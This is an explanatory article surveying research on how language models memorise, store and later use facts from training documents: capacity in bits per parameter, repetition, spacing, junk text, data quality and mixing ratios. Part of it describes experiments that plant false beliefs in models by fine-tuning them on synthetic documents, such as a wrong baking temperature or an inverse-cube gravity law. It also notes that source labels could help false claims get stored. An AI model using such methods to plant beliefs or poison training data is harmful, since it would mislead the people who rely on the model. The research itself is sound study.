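# Which training documents language models retain and later use

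## What does it mean for a model to retain a document and use it later?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Most current systems have billions of them. Developers train models on books, encyclopaedias, news, forum posts, advertising copy and other text collected from the web. The finished model does not keep a separate copy of these texts, so it can use a document later only through the parameters that the document helped to change.

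In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of experiments on synthetic text, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimate that a model can store at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter, and the web contains far more text than a model can store at that rate. Sources also contradict one another, even on simple facts such as dates and places. As a result, a model gains usable knowledge from some documents and little or none from others. To find out why, researchers first have to define "retaining" a document, which can mean at least three different things.

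### From a sentence to a change in the parameters

At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". When the model reaches the word "in", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" a probability of 0.001 (made-up figures). The next token in the document is "Rome". The training algorithm turns the model's poor guess into a number, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. Here the loss is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. With "Paris" in the document it would have been about 0.1. The algorithm then works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the parameters a little way in that direction:

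θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (how steeply the loss rises with each parameter) and η for the learning rate, a small number that keeps the step short. Real training runs average the loss over every token in a batch of many documents before each step, so one sentence makes only a small contribution among thousands, and later batches can move the same parameters back. The update makes "Rome" more probable because it was the next token in the document, regardless of whether the sentence is true.

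Pretraining is the first, long stage, in which a model starts from random parameters and is trained on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, chosen set, for instance on questions and answers so that it responds like an assistant. Many controlled experiments use fine-tuning to insert invented facts into an existing model, because pretraining a new one costs far more. The two stages can give different results, because a model in fine-tuning has already learned that the tower is in Paris, and the new text makes up a larger share of its training data. That larger share alone can change the outcome. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, mixed documents about invented events into ordinary web text at a rate of 5 per cent. They had also tried 50 and 100 per cent, but at those rates the models seemed to start memorising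 the documents word for word straight away, with no visible period of wider learning.

### Reciting, answering and treating as true

A model trained on the Eiffel Tower sentence may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This is verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. The model may also answer "Rome" to the question "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" This takes more than memorising the wording, since the question is worded differently from the document. Extractable knowledge is a stored fact that the model can give in answer to such a question. The model may also propose a flight to Rome when asked for directions to the tower, although the document didn't mention flights. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, use the directions example to explain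 internalising, by which they mean that the model treats the content of a training document as true when it answers related questions later.

A model can memorise a document and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models (124 to 682 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each person had only one biography, in one fixed wording, the models could memorise the text but answer almost no questions about it, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in larger models. Training on structured outlines of invented events brought the loss on those outlines close to zero, but improved answers to questions about the events less than training on ordinary articles did. There were few outlines, so the models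 saw each one many more times, which may account for part of the gap. Models also often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contained it.

Treating a claim as true is harder to define than answering questions about it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by directly changing a small set of its weights, without using a training document. They proposed two signs that a model knows a fact rather than only uttering it. Generalisation means that the change carries over to other wordings and contexts. Specificity means that it leaves other facts alone, so the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. In some tests, the edited model treated the tower as being in Rome when the prompt was about travel from Berlin, and it suggested Roman sights nearby.

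*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, showed the limits of this edit, mostly with the smaller model GPT-2. The edit worked only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". Given a prompt about Rome, the model still wrote about the Colosseum, and given one about Paris, it still placed the tower there. Similarly, an edit to the origin of "cheese" did not carry over to "fromage". Meng and colleagues had themselves listed as a limitation in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that their edits work in only one direction, so "A is B" and "B is A" need two separate edits. The post shows that a model can give a few impressive answers and contradict them in others, but it is not evidence about what training does, because a weight edit is not training on a document.

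### The tests

To test for verbatim memorisation, an experimenter gives the model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it, so long exact matches are very unlikely unless the model has stored something about the passage. Short matches may just be good guesses. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters and public training data, continues passages exactly. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries that postdate it. Given 50 tokens, the model produced the next ten exactly for 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on. It did the same for about 1.84 per cent of the passages it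 could not have seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to predictable text. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. False facts are harder to guess, since a model that had not trained on the claim would be unlikely to answer "Rome".

Failure to recite a passage, however, is weak evidence that a model has not retained it. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any original prose in a later book by the same author that it was not trained on. Passages covering only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues use "extractable" only for this recitable text, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li use it for facts in any wording.

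Extractable knowledge is usually tested with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without seeing the document. The most common score, exact match, is the share of answers identical to an accepted answer. It is easy to apply but strict, since "the Italian capital" would be marked wrong if the accepted answer were "Rome". It is harder to rule out other ways of reaching the right answer. The model may have seen the question in training, so Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on questions about half of their invented people and tested on the other half. The model may also guess. In experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, models scored above zero even on people they had no information about, because questions about gender or occupation have few plausible answers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document, and still found that Llama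 3.1 8B improved almost as much on multiple-choice questions about invented events it had not trained on as on questions about events it had. Part of the gain must have come from the general character of the documents, and they could not separate that part from the learning of individual facts.

Testing whether a model has internalised a document requires questions that the text doesn't directly answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that a meaningless name stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra, and later asked what the bearer of that name did. To answer "queen", the model has to combine the statement with something it already knew. They used this test to compare statements with different source tags. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked questions much further removed from the training text. They fine-tuned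 Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents built around one false claim, such as that cakes usually bake at 450 °F (the true figure is 350 °F), and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for commercial bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and had another model judge whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one. They also challenged the model by telling it that it had just trained on something false, or by having a second model argue with it over four turns.

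The model continued to treat most of the plausible falsehoods as true. It used the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We can't tell from a single question whether such a model has internalised the claim. It is better to treat internalisation as a matter of degree and measure it over a range of questions, since a result from one kind of question may not hold for another.

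A more sensitive measure compares the probabilities a model assigns to rival statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and the same sentence with "Paris". The preference score is the percentage of facts for which one source's version gets the higher probability. This method works with models too small to answer questions properly, and it can detect a preference even when the model would generate neither version. Comparing probabilities can also mislead. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities and scored it by the likelihood of competing names. The model always favored names that had appeared as completions in training, whatever description came before them, so the scores reflected which words were familiar rather than who matched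 the description.

### A document in the parameters and a document in the prompt

A user can also paste the document into the prompt, the text that the model receives at the time of use. This does not change the model's parameters, and the information is no longer available once the prompt is gone. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) defines a model's parametric knowledge as its response to the question without added context, and does not require the response to be correct. The closed-book tests measure this kind of knowledge.

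A model may use a document differently when it is in the prompt than when the model has been trained on it. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, a model with the whole set of celebrity descriptions in its prompt could go from description to name almost without error, although the documents gave them only in the other order. After fine-tuning on the same documents, it got almost none right. The gap was smaller with 2,200 articles about an interlocking system of invented categories, where fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported them. So a model can do badly on a test even when it has stored a document's content, because trained knowledge is less flexible.

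When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the prompt, the models they tested would use it in their work but often abandon it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found something similar with Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. Models trained on documents about the fact were much more likely to present it as established knowledge. A reader can't tell from such an answer which document it came from or how good that document was.

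Findings differ on whether models follow the prompt or their parameters when the two conflict. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore the supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models followed a fluent false passage 96 per cent of the time, and even an irrelevant passage displaced the trained answer in over 60 per cent of cases across six models. The result seems to depend largely on how coherent the passage is. In either case, an answer given with a document in the prompt is poor evidence of what the parameters hold.

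A model's parameters can also hold conflicting information. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes the symptom as different answers to differently phrased versions of one question. Training on sources that disagree is one obvious way this can happen.

### Four things that "a good source" can mean

Accuracy is how well a text matches the world. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is inaccurate whether it appears in a forum post or an encyclopaedia.

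Agreement with other documents is a separate property from truth. If every timetable and travel guide in the training text put the tower in Rome, the sentence would still be false, but it would help a model predict the rest of the text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call a source reliable in this sense if its statements are consistent with other training data. They expect a Wikipedia article to be more useful than a post on 4chan because it helps predict a wider variety of text.

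Style covers spelling, register and layout, and is separate from accuracy. A badly typed comment may correctly name a city that a polished article gets wrong. The density of useful facts differs from both style and accuracy. In Allen-Zhu and Li's 2024 experiments, "junk" text represents the large part of the web that contains little worth knowing. A page of small talk may contain no false statements and still take up part of a model's training.

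These properties tend to occur together on the real web, so the experiments vary them separately, usually with invented facts. Accuracy differs from the others because the loss depends only on the tokens in the documents, not on the tower they describe. If training favours true statements, it must do so through something in the text or in the model. True accounts may agree with each other more often, be written more carefully, or fit better with what the model has already learned.

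## How do repetition, wording and timing decide what a model stores?

A model may recall a fact from an encyclopaedia better than one from a forum simply because the encyclopaedia's fact appeared more often in its training data. Other websites copy and paraphrase encyclopaedias, so the same fact appears many times and in many wordings. Repetition, wording and timing affect what a model retains from any document, whatever its quality, so an experiment has to control for them to show that the quality of a source matters. Most measurements use invented facts, because researchers then know exactly what the model trained on and how often.

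### Counting stored knowledge in bits

For their 2024 estimate of two bits per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program picked these at random, so the information in them is easy to count. There were 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates, and it takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16, bits to single one out. With 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two possible pronouns, the total for each person is

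log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

The city of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. The name adds a few bits more.

Allen-Zhu and Li subtract the model's remaining uncertainty from this total, calculating it from the loss on only the tokens that state the facts. For example, identifying a person's university takes about 8.2 bits, and they subtract one bit if the model gives the right university a probability of one half. The capacity ratio is the sum of the results for all the people, divided by the number of parameters.

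The ratio depends on the number of exposures, meaning how many times a given fact appears in training, in any wording. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure was about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of nearly four million of these people. Architecture made little difference at 1,000 exposures, but at 100, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs.

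Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. That comparison is much less certain than the measurement, because it relies on a guess that about 20 billion words of text contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge and assumes that every fact appears often enough in training for the model to store it.

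Other experiments found different ratios of bits stored to parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured how many bits the trained model saves when used to encode a sequence, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on its own family of small models and got only 0.78 to 0.83. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 with random strings of zeros and ones. In all these studies, the amount stored grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the constant depends on the data, the length of training and what the researchers count as stored. It is safer to use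 the ratio to compare conditions within one experiment than to treat it as a fixed property of language models.

Too few exposures also reduced how much a model stored from the random sequences. When Morris and colleagues trained one model on 8 million sequences, it stored little more than half as much as it did from smaller sets. Each sequence appeared only about 250 times in that run, and they expected the total to keep rising with more training. With real web text, models stored details of individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then relied more on patterns shared by many passages. After training on the largest of these data sets, which contained no duplicates, the models reproduced training passages hardly more often than passages that were not in their training data.

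### One wording or many

A capacity ratio does not measure whether a model can use what it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated a single fixed biography of each person 1,000 times and still measured nearly 2 bits per parameter. But in their earlier 2023 experiments, models trained on similar fixed biographies were almost unable to answer questions. Accuracy rose sharply when they wrote several biographies of each person from different sentence templates or shuffled the sentence order.

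They attribute the difference to where in the text the model makes the information available. They used simple classifiers to test at which words of a biography a person's details could be read from the model's internal activations. Suppose a woman's biography always gives her full name and date of birth, then says in the next sentence that she grew up in Princeton. The model can learn to produce "Princeton" from the whole run of words before it. A question contains her name but not those words, so the model doesn't produce the city. If the sentences vary, the name is the only dependable cue, and in that case the classifiers could read nearly all the details at the name.

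A model can sometimes answer questions about facts it has seen in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, although every biography had only one wording. They also found that including varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, improved answers about people with only one. Real pretraining data contains both questions and varied text, so models trained on it can probably use a fact seen in one wording more reliably than models in the experiment that had neither.

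In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions. After training on 16 exact copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail almost every time when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. Training on paraphrases improved answers from the name alone when there were many copies. However, a model trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, still failed on the original questions.

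### How a fact builds up and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked individual facts step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed normal pretraining from saved intermediate versions of OLMo, an open model, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages on invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In one condition, a passage appeared ten times word for word, 100 training steps apart. In another, it appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and in a third only once. After each step, they measured the probability of a key phrase in the original sentence, in a reworded sentence and in a statement that combined several parts of the passage.

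Every exposure raised these probabilities within a few steps, after which they sank until the next one. The gain was largest for the original sentence and smallest for the combined statements. The share of the gain that remained, R, fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two times after the last peak, and a is the decay constant, which is larger when forgetting is faster. Each doubling of the time since that peak removes the same share of the original gain, so most of the forgetting happens early.

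Exact copies gave larger gains than paraphrases but faded somewhat faster. For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens, the decay constant on the original sentences was 0.25 with copies and 0.21 with paraphrases; on reworded sentences, it was 0.25 and 0.23. By the end of the 2,000 steps, the two conditions had reached about the same level, and in the latest version of the model the decay constants on reworded sentences were equal. Wording mattered far less here than in the biographies. One reason may be that OLMo had already trained on a lot of varied text. Another is that Chang and colleagues measured changes in probability, not the model's answers to questions.

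If the straight line continues, R reaches zero after some interval, which Chang and colleagues call the learnability threshold. They hypothesize, by extrapolation, that knowledge of a fact can never build up if exposures to it are further apart than this, however long training lasts. They expect the threshold to vary between kinds of facts. It also depends on the training set-up. When they cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated threshold, measured in tokens, became dozens of times shorter.

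A simulation in *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) produces the same kind of limit from simple assumptions. It has 10,000 independent memories, each a single number. Training strengthens some of them far more often than others, and all of them shrink by 1.5 per cent after every 32 updates. At first, longer training brings more of the rarely strengthened memories above the cut-off for retention, but eventually the shrinkage limits how rarely a memory can be strengthened and still be retained. The simulation contains no language model, so it shows only that uneven repetition and steady forgetting are enough to produce such a limit.

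The inserted texts in *Hubble* are a better test of whether spacing matters in real pretraining. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. At the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every test than the one trained on 100 billion, where the copies were closer together. The number of copies therefore means little unless we also know how much other text separated them. The larger model also needed fewer copies than the smaller one to memorise a text.

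### Early and late in training

A model has more time to forget a text that appears early in training. Wei and colleagues trained six further models, each with 1 billion parameters, and included the inserted texts during only part of the run. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter showed no sign of having memorised them by the end of the run, while the model trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than one trained on them throughout.

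Very early text has another disadvantage, because the model may not yet be able to store facts efficiently. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, then tested it on each person's facts in wordings it had not seen for that person. The model quickly learned which universities and cities were common overall, but it then stopped improving for a long stretch before it began to learn who had studied where. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

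They argue that during the plateau the model is learning to carry information from the name to the place where it has to predict the detail. To test this, they restarted training with attention patterns taken from a model further along in training. These patterns determine which earlier words the model draws on at each position. When the patterns came from a model that had passed the plateau, the restarted run had no plateau.

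Uneven repetition shortened the plateau too, since a few people who appeared often were enough for the model to learn the general skill. But the model then learned about everyone else more slowly. The best schedule Zucchet and colleagues found was to train on a subset of people first and then on all of them equally.

Nguyen and colleagues found that when a model memorised random sequences of 100 bits, those it memorised later in training needed fewer presentations. When they replaced the whole training set with new sequences, accuracy fell to chance at once, but the model learned the new set much faster than it had learned the first. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation, but by then it had lost the original set.

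Chang and colleagues, however, found no such improvement. OLMo gained about as much from an exposure after 170 billion tokens of training as after 1.5 trillion. The results may be compatible, because the synthetic experiments start from random parameters, whereas OLMo had probably passed any such plateau long before the first version Chang and colleagues tested. The latest version did forget exact copies more slowly, but they traced this to the lower learning rate near the end of pretraining. The difference disappeared when they trained all versions at the same rate.

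Later training can also destroy what a model has stored. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in restored some of this knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. In the many experiments that insert facts by fine-tuning, the model may therefore lose older knowledge for reasons unrelated to the new documents' content.

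The choice of which old texts a developer mixes back in also matters. *When to Review* (2026) compares a schedule of spaced reviews with a random choice of old examples, under the same total budget. The schedule did better by 23.8 percentage points on old knowledge in TinyLlama, a small open model, and also did better in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper attributes the gain to scheduling, not exposure alone. However, an equal total does not guarantee that each fact came up equally often, so part of the gain may come from extra exposures to facts the model was about to forget.

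### What makes a fact rare

Early work on real models had already linked knowledge to frequency. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest facts. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B were also less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Even on popular subjects, GPT-4 answered only 48 per cent of general questions correctly. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores are out of date.

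A model's size still limits how many obscure facts it can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this link to estimate the unpublished parameter counts of models. It also cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

The controlled experiments help clarify what "rare" means. A fact found in few documents appears few times, at long intervals and usually in few wordings, and counting documents cannot separate these three factors. Developers can add exposures and wordings without collecting new facts. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 versions of each biography and trained on each version 25 times, again giving 1,000 exposures. The capacity ratio was only slightly lower than when nearly every exposure had new wording.

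### Comparing two sources fairly

To test whether a model learns more from encyclopaedia articles than from forum posts, an experimenter needs to present each fact the same number of times in both, at similar intervals and in the same number of wordings. Matching only the number of tokens is not enough, because an article may state more facts in the same space, or state one fact several times. Wording matters because if the articles paraphrase a fact ten times while the forum posts repeat one sentence ten times, the model may learn more from the articles just because their wording varies.

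Both kinds of document should appear throughout training in random order. If the articles came last, they would have the advantage that Wei and colleagues found for texts in the final quarter. Order can also mislead researchers who look for traces of the source inside the model. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can detect from a model's activations how recently the model trained on something, so a classifier that seems to separate articles from posts might be separating new text from old.

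The experimenter has to compare models of the same size, and preferably repeat the comparison at several sizes. In a small model that has run out of capacity, storing one fact leaves less room for another, so even a slight bias toward one source could decide which fact the model keeps. A larger model might keep both, which would make the difference between the sources hard to see. Finally, some facts are easier to learn than others. The experimenter can control for this by assigning facts to the two sources at random, as Wei and colleagues did with the number of copies, or by training a second model with the assignment reversed.

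## How much valuable knowledge is lost when good text is mixed with junk?

Facts share a model's capacity with everything else in the training data. Developers have long filtered web text because they expect poor pages to make a model worse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this and other practices in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by pretraining 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered data. Question answering improved by 2.5 per cent on average when they removed the 9 per cent of web pages that an automatic quality classifier ranked lowest. When they left out one source at a time from a mixed collection, scores fell most without Common Crawl, a broad and uneven scrape of the web, and hardly at all without Wikipedia. They concluded that variety among sources matters more than quality or size.

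However, Common Crawl made up 27 per cent of that collection and Wikipedia 2 per cent, so the effects of variety and amount are hard to separate. Test scores also don't measure how many facts a model has stored.

### Useful biographies among 100 million strangers

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how junk affects the number of facts a model stores by training models on a mix of two sets of invented biographies. One eighth of the tokens described the "useful" people, who numbered between 50,000 and 1 million depending on the run, and each person's details appeared 100 times during training. The rest of the tokens were junk, describing 100 million other people. Both sets used the same sentence templates and pool of names, so a biography's style didn't show which set it came from.

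"Useful" here means only that a person's details keep recurring during training; all of the people are invented, so the details aren't true. "Junk" means random facts that hardly ever recur, though they are as well written as the rest. A run with 200,000 useful people contained 20 million useful biographies and, at a ratio of seven junk biographies to each useful one, about 140 million junk biographies, or 1.4 for each junk person. Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2, which seems to leave out that ratio. Both figures are far too low for a model to learn much about any one junk person.

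With this junk in the mixture, the capacity ratio for the useful facts was up to 20 times lower than with training on the useful biographies alone, even though each useful fact appeared equally often in both cases. More training recovered most of the loss. The ratio was 3 times lower than the original figure with 300 exposures, 1.5 times lower with 600, and 1.3 times lower with 1,000.

All these factors are relative to the same baseline of 100 exposures without junk. A model trained without junk for 1,000 exposures stores about twice as much as that baseline, so at 1,000 exposures junk still reduces the amount stored by a factor of roughly 2.6. Training with junk for 1,000 exposures also requires processing 80 times as much text as the baseline run.

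Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the drop, because Allen-Zhu and Li tried a wider range of learning rates for the conditions that did badly than for those that did well. The drop was also about the same whether useful and junk biographies shared a 512-token stretch of text or appeared in separate ones.

### Junk that repeats itself

When the junk seven eighths of the training text instead described only 1,000 people, over and over in new wordings, the model stored as many useful facts as it did with no junk. Even a small model can soon store the details of 1,000 people, which come to only about 48,000 bits. After that, the loss on them is close to zero, so they probably do little to change the parameters. Random junk never becomes predictable, so it keeps producing large updates that add no lasting knowledge.

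Repetition is not always harmless. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one fact and then ten others in sequence. It correctly answered only 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the original fact when each later fact came as one repeated statement, but 44 to 48 per cent when the later facts came as varied examples. In the junk experiment, the wording of the repeated biographies kept changing, and they alternated with the useful ones throughout training, so the model was repeatedly trained on facts it might otherwise have lost.

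Related facts may also interfere with each other. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues in which common facts suppressed recall of rarer, related ones. This is unlikely to happen in biographies with randomly chosen details, but on the real web, a much-repeated fact about a famous person could well interfere with recall of a fact about an obscure relative.

### A special token before useful text

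Allen-Zhu and Li then returned to the random-junk mixture and put the same special token at the start of every useful biography. With 100 exposures, this raised the capacity ratio from a twentieth of the junk-free figure to half of it. With 300 exposures, the ratio matched the junk-free figure, which the unlabelled mixture had not quite reached even after 1,000.

As a rough example, a model with 100 million parameters that stores 1 bit in each can hold 100 million bits. At 47.6 bits per person, that is enough for about 2.1 million biographies. The table applies the measured ratios to this figure.

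| Training text | Exposures per useful fact | Capacity relative to 100 exposures without junk | Rough number of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 1 | 2.1 million |
| With repetitive junk | 100 | 1 | 2.1 million |
| With random junk | 100 | 1/20 | 105,000 |
| With random junk | 300 | 1/3 | 700,000 |
| With random junk | 600 | 1/1.5 | 1.4 million |
| With random junk | 1,000 | 1/1.3 | 1.6 million |
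| With random junk, token before useful text | 100 | 1/2 | 1.05 million |
| With random junk, token before useful text | 300 | about 1 | 2.1 million |

These numbers don't include the bits needed for people's names. They also depend on the ratios holding for more people than the junk experiments included, which was at most 1 million. A model that stores 5 million bits of useful knowledge may have a few details about many people instead of 105,000 complete biographies.

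Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can detect on their own which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritize learning from them. The token meant nothing to the model when training began, so the model must have learned its significance from the data, which partly supports their conclusion. They compare the token to "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and predict that adding domain names to all pretraining text would greatly increase the knowledge a model stores. Later experiments tested real web addresses as labels.

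But according to a footnote in the paper, the method also works if the token marks every junk biography and the useful ones have no label. So the label only has to separate the useful text from the junk. This fits the idea that the model gives priority to useful text, because a missing label is also a cue. It also fits a simpler explanation, in which the model doesn't rank its sources at all.

The simpler explanation is that people in the junk and useful biographies have similar names. There are 160 million possible combinations of first, middle and last name, and the junk biographies use 100 million of them. Almost every useful person shares two names out of three with hundreds of junk people who were born and educated elsewhere. Without a label, training on those near-namesakes may keep disturbing what the model has stored about the useful person. A label lets the model give different predictions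 for the two sets, so the stored details are less likely to be disturbed. We can't tell from the capacity measurements which explanation is right.

The experiment also had only two sources, one entirely useful and the other entirely junk. Real domains contain some of each, and it has yet to be shown that a model could use such labels to rank them more finely. Whatever the mechanism, the label helped with facts that recur, so a label on false claims copied from site to site should help a model store them just as well.

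### Corrupted text

Other researchers have tried to put the quality of data into a general formula. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, extended a widely used equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Q the quality of the data, which runs from just above 0 to 1. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model and the data set become. A, B, α, β and γ are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

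In their language-modelling experiments, Q was the share of text samples they left unchanged. In each of the other samples, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones. They trained small eight-layer models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens of web text, with Q between 0.5 and 1, and the best fit for γ was 0.39 to 0.40. For English-to-German translation, where they blanked out tokens instead of swapping them, γ was only 0.17 to 0.19. They used one model size for each task, so they didn't estimate A or α.

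Subramanyam and colleagues take these low values of γ as a sign that models cope well with moderate corruption, which seems too optimistic for language modelling. The exponent on the amount of data, β, was also about 0.40, so the formula depends in practice on D × Q, the amount of clean text. A corpus with half of its samples corrupted was about as useful as the clean half alone. The corrupted samples did no harm, but they added almost nothing, even though half of their tokens were intact.

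This penalty is much smaller than the one in the biography experiments, where the junk made the training text eight times longer and reduced the useful share to one eighth. D × Q stays the same in that case, so the formula would predict no drop in performance, although a Q of one eighth is far outside the range that Subramanyam and colleagues tested. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can easily distinguish scrambled text from ordinary text, whereas the junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones. Another is that the formula predicts average loss on web text, which would barely change if a model forgot many rare facts.

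Q also has nothing to do with truth in these experiments. An untouched article full of errors would count as clean.

### A minimum share of the training text

Models learned less from the biographies above when the rest of their training text contained nothing worth storing. Good text can interfere with learning facts even more. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages filtered for educational value. They trained models with the Pythia architecture, most with 14 to 410 million parameters, and tested whether they could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

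A model with 70 million parameters got less than 1 per cent of the details right when biographies of 320,000 people made up a quarter or less of its training text. It got 7 per cent right when the share was 30 per cent, and 58 per cent when it was 45 per cent. The change was steeper in a 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, whose accuracy rose from almost zero at a share of 30 per cent to 80 per cent at a share of 40 per cent. Model size also had this kind of effect. With the mixture held constant, accuracy stayed near zero in smaller models and rose above 60 per cent once the models passed a certain size.

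Longer training did not help here, although it had repaired most of the damage from random junk. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies at 20 per cent of the text and trained the 70-million-parameter model until each one had appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still close to zero. The model was large enough to hold the facts. At 2 bits per parameter, it would have had room for all 320,000 people about nine times over, assuming around 47.6 bits for each.

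They explain this by comparing what the model gains from one more bit of storage. Suppose that facts make up a share r of the training text, and that each fact accounts for a fraction p of that share. Storing one more bit about a fact then lowers the average loss by r × p. The same bit could instead go towards predicting web text. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α, as experiments suggest, an extra bit there lowers the average loss by (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1). A model that makes the best use of its capacity will store the facts only if

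r × p > (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

Web text always contains more detail to learn, so a small model can use all its capacity on that detail and store none of the facts. As model size M grows, learning more web detail helps less, and at some point storing the facts becomes a better use of capacity. When facts are a small part of the data, the minimum frequency at which a model will learn a fact is roughly proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

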